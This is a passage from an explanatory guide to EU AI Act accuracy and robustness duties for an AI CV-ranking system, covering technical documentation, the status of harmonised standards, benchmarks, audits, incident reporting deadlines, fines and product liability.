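| 3: capabilities and limits | Precision and recall, overall and by group, with intervals | Do the instructions for use give the same figures? |
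| 4: choice of metrics | Why these metrics suit a ranked list | Would another reasonable metric change the verdict? |
| 5: risk management | Remaining risks and the fallback plan | When did staff last restore an old version? |
| 6: changes made | A history of versions and corrections | Did the company retest after each one? |
| 7: standards | Standards followed, and the solutions used where it followed none | Does the standard cover this requirement? |
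| 8: declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Does it name the version on sale? |
| 9: monitoring | The plan for checking performance after release | Who can stop the system? |

Annex IV has no separate item for backups, so the fallback plan appears here under risk management. A company that works through the annex item by item could easily leave the plan out.

The most useful check is to compare the rows. If the first row describes a system that ranks applicants for "all retail jobs" but the test reports cover only shop assistants and warehouse staff, the file is inconsistent. The company can either test the system on accountants and buyers or narrow the intended purpose. Narrowing the purpose is cheaper, but the sales department must also change its brochures.

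The European Union's 2026 amendment simplifies the documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, but their systems must still meet the same requirements.

### The state of the standards

Article 15 sets no figures, so harmonised standards should give assessors the criteria for judging the file. The European Commission explains that if a provider follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, the authorities have to disprove conformity. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only those requirements.

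In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas. The two bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025. The second deadline was August 2025 according to European Parliament Research, but August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. They missed it on either date, because by then they had published only the standard on quality management.

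| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

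#### Quality management

At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard supporting the AI Act, after the formal vote had closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

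EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including how it manages suppliers, controls changes, monitors released systems and reports serious incidents. In their October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC explained "quality" as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The presumption helps the software company with Article 17 but not Article 15. The company could follow every clause on organisation and still not know how often its rankings should be right.

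#### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The numbering of the draft standards on accuracy and robustness changed in 2026, so a provider could consult the wrong document. An earlier list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards, puts both subjects in Part 2 of prEN 18229. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) assigned Part 2 to transparency and Part 3 to human oversight. On 4 August, the German standards body DIN opened projects for accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. DIN's entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although it describes a standard on transparency. AESIA plans to update its robustness guide, which still uses the old numbering.

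These two standards, on accuracy and robustness, may well come too late to have legal effect when the requirements start to apply to hiring. EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its enquiry (the stage for public comments and a first vote) to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the two drafts would have to enter their enquiry by December 2026 to be ready in time. DIN's entries for them do not list a draft yet.

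The cybersecurity draft is further ahead. CEN-CENELEC submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and plan to publish it on 12 January 2027, but its catalogue entry lists no vote after the enquiry. After publication, the Commission must review it before citing it.

Until these standards have legal effect, the software company has to describe its own solutions under point 7 of Annex IV and justify them by reference to the generally acknowledged state of the art. It can use the draft standards as evidence of good practice, but not as proof of compliance.

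#### The fast track and the objections to it

A European standard normally needs two votes, one at the enquiry and a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary exception for AI that lets CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish if the enquiry has a positive result. They then start work immediately on the next version, which deals with the comments.

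The fast track saves months, and providers may prefer an imperfect standard to none. But suppose a disability organisation points out during the enquiry that a robustness test leaves out CVs written with assistive software. The bodies could publish the standard without fixing the test. If the Commission cited that standard, providers would benefit from the presumption until a corrected version replaced it. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, but it checks compatibility with the AI Act and might miss an engineering weakness that experts had already reported.

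CEN and CENELEC held a formal vote on EN 18286. A formal vote would also be sensible for the accuracy and robustness standards, because a gap in their tests would directly affect the people a system assesses.

Critics also object to how the bodies work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders can comment during an enquiry without belonging to a national standards body. However, the new calendar strictly limits the time for resolving comments. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness.

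Even a finished standard can be hard to obtain. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access, so researchers often work with other definitions of robustness. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue. An applicant rejected by an AI system has the same interest in reading the standard an authority uses to judge that system.

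### Benchmarks and checklists

The benchmarks that the Commission must encourage under Article 15(2) could fill part of the gap. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way to score the answers. For hiring, it might consist of 2,000 anonymised applications, each judged by three recruiters from different companies. The chain could then compare products directly, which it cannot do while every provider chooses its own applications and metric.

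If the whole benchmark were public, providers would soon train on it. An independent laboratory should therefore keep part of it secret and replace that part regularly. A good score would still not show that the system works for the chain's own applicants, who may apply for jobs or write in languages that the benchmark does not cover.

ALTAI, the self-assessment list that the expert group published in 2020, includes questions about exposure to attack, tested fallback plans and the conditions that affect reproducibility. AESIA also offers a self-assessment questionnaire with its guides. Completing either one does not create a presumption of conformity.

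A list of yes-or-no questions is good for finding what a company forgot. If nobody can say whether a fallback plan exists, it probably doesn't. An assessor learns much less from a "yes", because two companies may both answer that they have tested their recovery plans when one restored its whole system last month and the other copied back a single file two years ago. A better form would ask for the date, the version, the result, the limit set beforehand and the name of the person responsible.

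Adding up the answers into a single score is also risky, because a company that passes 65 of 66 checks scores 98 per cent even if the check it fails is a crucial one, such as whether anybody can stop the system.

#### Research that turns the law into checks

In December 2025 Buscemi and colleagues published a list of 66 checks. They grouped the AI Act's duties under the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines and added four more: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these eleven into 48 smaller requirements, then searched technical standards, an auditors' manual, the GDPR and scientific papers for ways to check each one.

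They classified each check as a *control*, which confirms that a procedure or safeguard exists, or a *test*, which measures what happens. They also noted whether the check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. Five of those are for technical robustness: stress testing, drift detection, deliberate fault injection, simulated attacks and calibration. The two controls for robustness cover spare components and the handover to a human. None of these tests or controls covers feedback loops, although Article 15 has a separate rule on them. Accuracy metrics appear mainly under technical documentation.

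The researchers are trying the list with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania on a real system that monitors a vehicle's internal communication network for signs of a cyberattack. Engineers tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks, and the system sends uncertain detections to a person. Other entries describe work to do, such as monitoring for drift after a software update. The case study applies six of the seven robustness checks, omitting fault injection.

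The paper reports no pass marks, failures or comparison between assessors. It shows that engineers can relate the list to a real product, but not that two assessors would reach the same verdict. Researchers could test this by giving ten assessors the same file with a few known faults in it. If only three noticed that the drift monitor was switched off, the list would need a better question about drift monitoring.

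### Which evidence deserves the most weight

Tests of single components don't measure the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose the text extraction handles 97 per cent of CVs correctly, and the model is right about 95 per cent of correctly extracted ones. If the system gets a CV right only when both steps succeed, it is right about 92 per cent of the time. A company that declared 95 per cent based on the model alone would mislead others in the supply chain. The declared figure should come from a test of the complete product, from the uploaded file to the list on the recruiter's screen. Component tests help engineers find the cause of a bad result and can reveal rare faults that a general test would miss.

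Choosing between self-assessment and outside audit is difficult. The provider knows its product best and can test it every week, but it also profits from a favourable result and chooses the metric, the test data and when to stop testing. An outside auditor such as a notified body is more independent, although the provider pays it. Outside audits also cost more, may delay corrections and depend on a supply of qualified auditors.

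A limited outside test would solve much of this problem. Suppose the company declares a recall of 90 per cent, and an auditor tries the system on applications the company has never seen. If the system finds 120 of 150 suitable applicants, its recall is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 73 to 86. The declared figure is then very hard to defend for these applicants. Recruiters would have to read some 3,000 applications to find 150 suitable people. That takes about 200 hours, a modest amount of work for a product that many employers use.

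Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and other listed uses. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A few hundred independent retests would give it much better evidence for this decision than a survey of providers' opinions.

Assessors also have to choose between fixed thresholds and documented reasons. Anyone can check whether recall is above 85 per cent, but no single minimum suits every use. A written justification can take account of the use, but a skilled writer can justify almost any result after the test. The provider should therefore set its own threshold and explain it in a document dated before the test. If the system misses the threshold, the provider can still argue that the result is acceptable, but an assessor will see that the provider has changed its position.

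### When a released system fails

Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as customers use it, rather than just wait for complaints. A business that uses the system must monitor it too, and inform the provider if it finds a serious problem.

Suppose the Sunday-night update runs on 5 March 2028, and the recruiters notice on Thursday 9 March that every CV in one format has scored zero. The company must correct the fault, and withdraw or disable the system if necessary. It must also inform its other customers, who may have installed the same update.

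Whether the provider has to report a fault as a *serious incident* under Article 73 depends on the harm. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If all sorts of people use the affected format, the update may wrongly reject 600 of the 3,000 applicants without being a serious incident. But if blind applicants use the format because it works with their screen readers, the same fault may amount to disability discrimination, and so may have to be reported.

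In that case, the company must report to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the breach, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. If it learns of the incident on 9 March, it must report by 24 March. It may send an incomplete report first.

The company also has to investigate, but it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause before it informs the authority. It can still restore the old version promptly if it first makes a complete copy of the faulty version and its logs and tells the authority what it is about to do.

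Other laws have shorter deadlines, and one event can require several reports:

| Event | Report to | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident under the AI Act, general rule | Market surveillance authority | 15 days |
| Death | Market surveillance authority | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority | 2 days |
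| Personal data breach that puts people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident under the Cyber Resilience Act | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |

#### Reports of exploited vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to submit three reports on an actively exploited vulnerability: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. After a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties already apply, but the technical standards are only starting to appear. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the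 first one to 18 November 2026.

Hidden text in a CV may not trigger a report. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and applicants who hide keywords may not fit that description. If an intruder uses a weakness to alter the hiring records, the company clearly must report it and has one day to send its warning.

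#### Fines

Once the requirements apply, a provider that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €40 million up to €1.2 million. Giving false or misleading information to an authority or a notified body can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

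Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what the company did to limit the harm. A wrong ranking is not by itself a breach, because the Act does not require perfect accuracy. An authority would have to show that the level of accuracy was inappropriate, the precautions were too weak or the declared figure was false. Without standards for accuracy and robustness, proving either of the first two could take a long dispute between experts. A false figure is much easier to prove, so providers have good reason to declare modest figures with honest intervals.

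### Compensation for harm

Fines go to the state, so people who suffer harm must bring a separate claim for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and software counts as a product even if customers use it only as an online service. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

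Suppose that in January 2027 a woman buys an insulin pump that keeps learning from her readings. In March 2028 it gives her an overdose, and she needs hospital treatment.

If the pump learned a dangerous pattern, the manufacturer cannot defend itself simply by showing that the pump worked well on the day of sale. A court must consider the effect of the pump's ability to learn when judging whether it was as safe as people may expect. The defence that a defect did not exist at the time of sale also fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing updates under the manufacturer's control. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

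If an attacker used a security flaw to change the dose, the court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer cannot pay the injured person less on the ground that the attacker also contributed to the harm. It may pay less, or nothing, if the injured person carelessly ignored a security update that would have prevented the attack.

If the pump breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the pump was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A breach of Article 15 would very probably count. But Article 15 will not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so in March she would have to rely on the existing rules for medical devices.

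She may also need evidence that only the manufacturer has. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The order can cover only evidence that the manufacturer still has, so a short retention period for logs may weaken her case. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows that they are likely.

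Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim damages from the state for the delay. Her position could therefore depend for a while on where she lives.

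The directive does little for a rejected job applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Neither a lost salary nor discrimination is enough for a claim on its own. Only individuals can claim, so the chain must rely on its contract with the software company to recover its own losses.

The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant can still sue the chain under equality law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove that there was none. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR if unlawful use of her personal data harmed her. But if the system ranked her last because of an ordinary software fault, and neither law was broken, she may have no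 claim.
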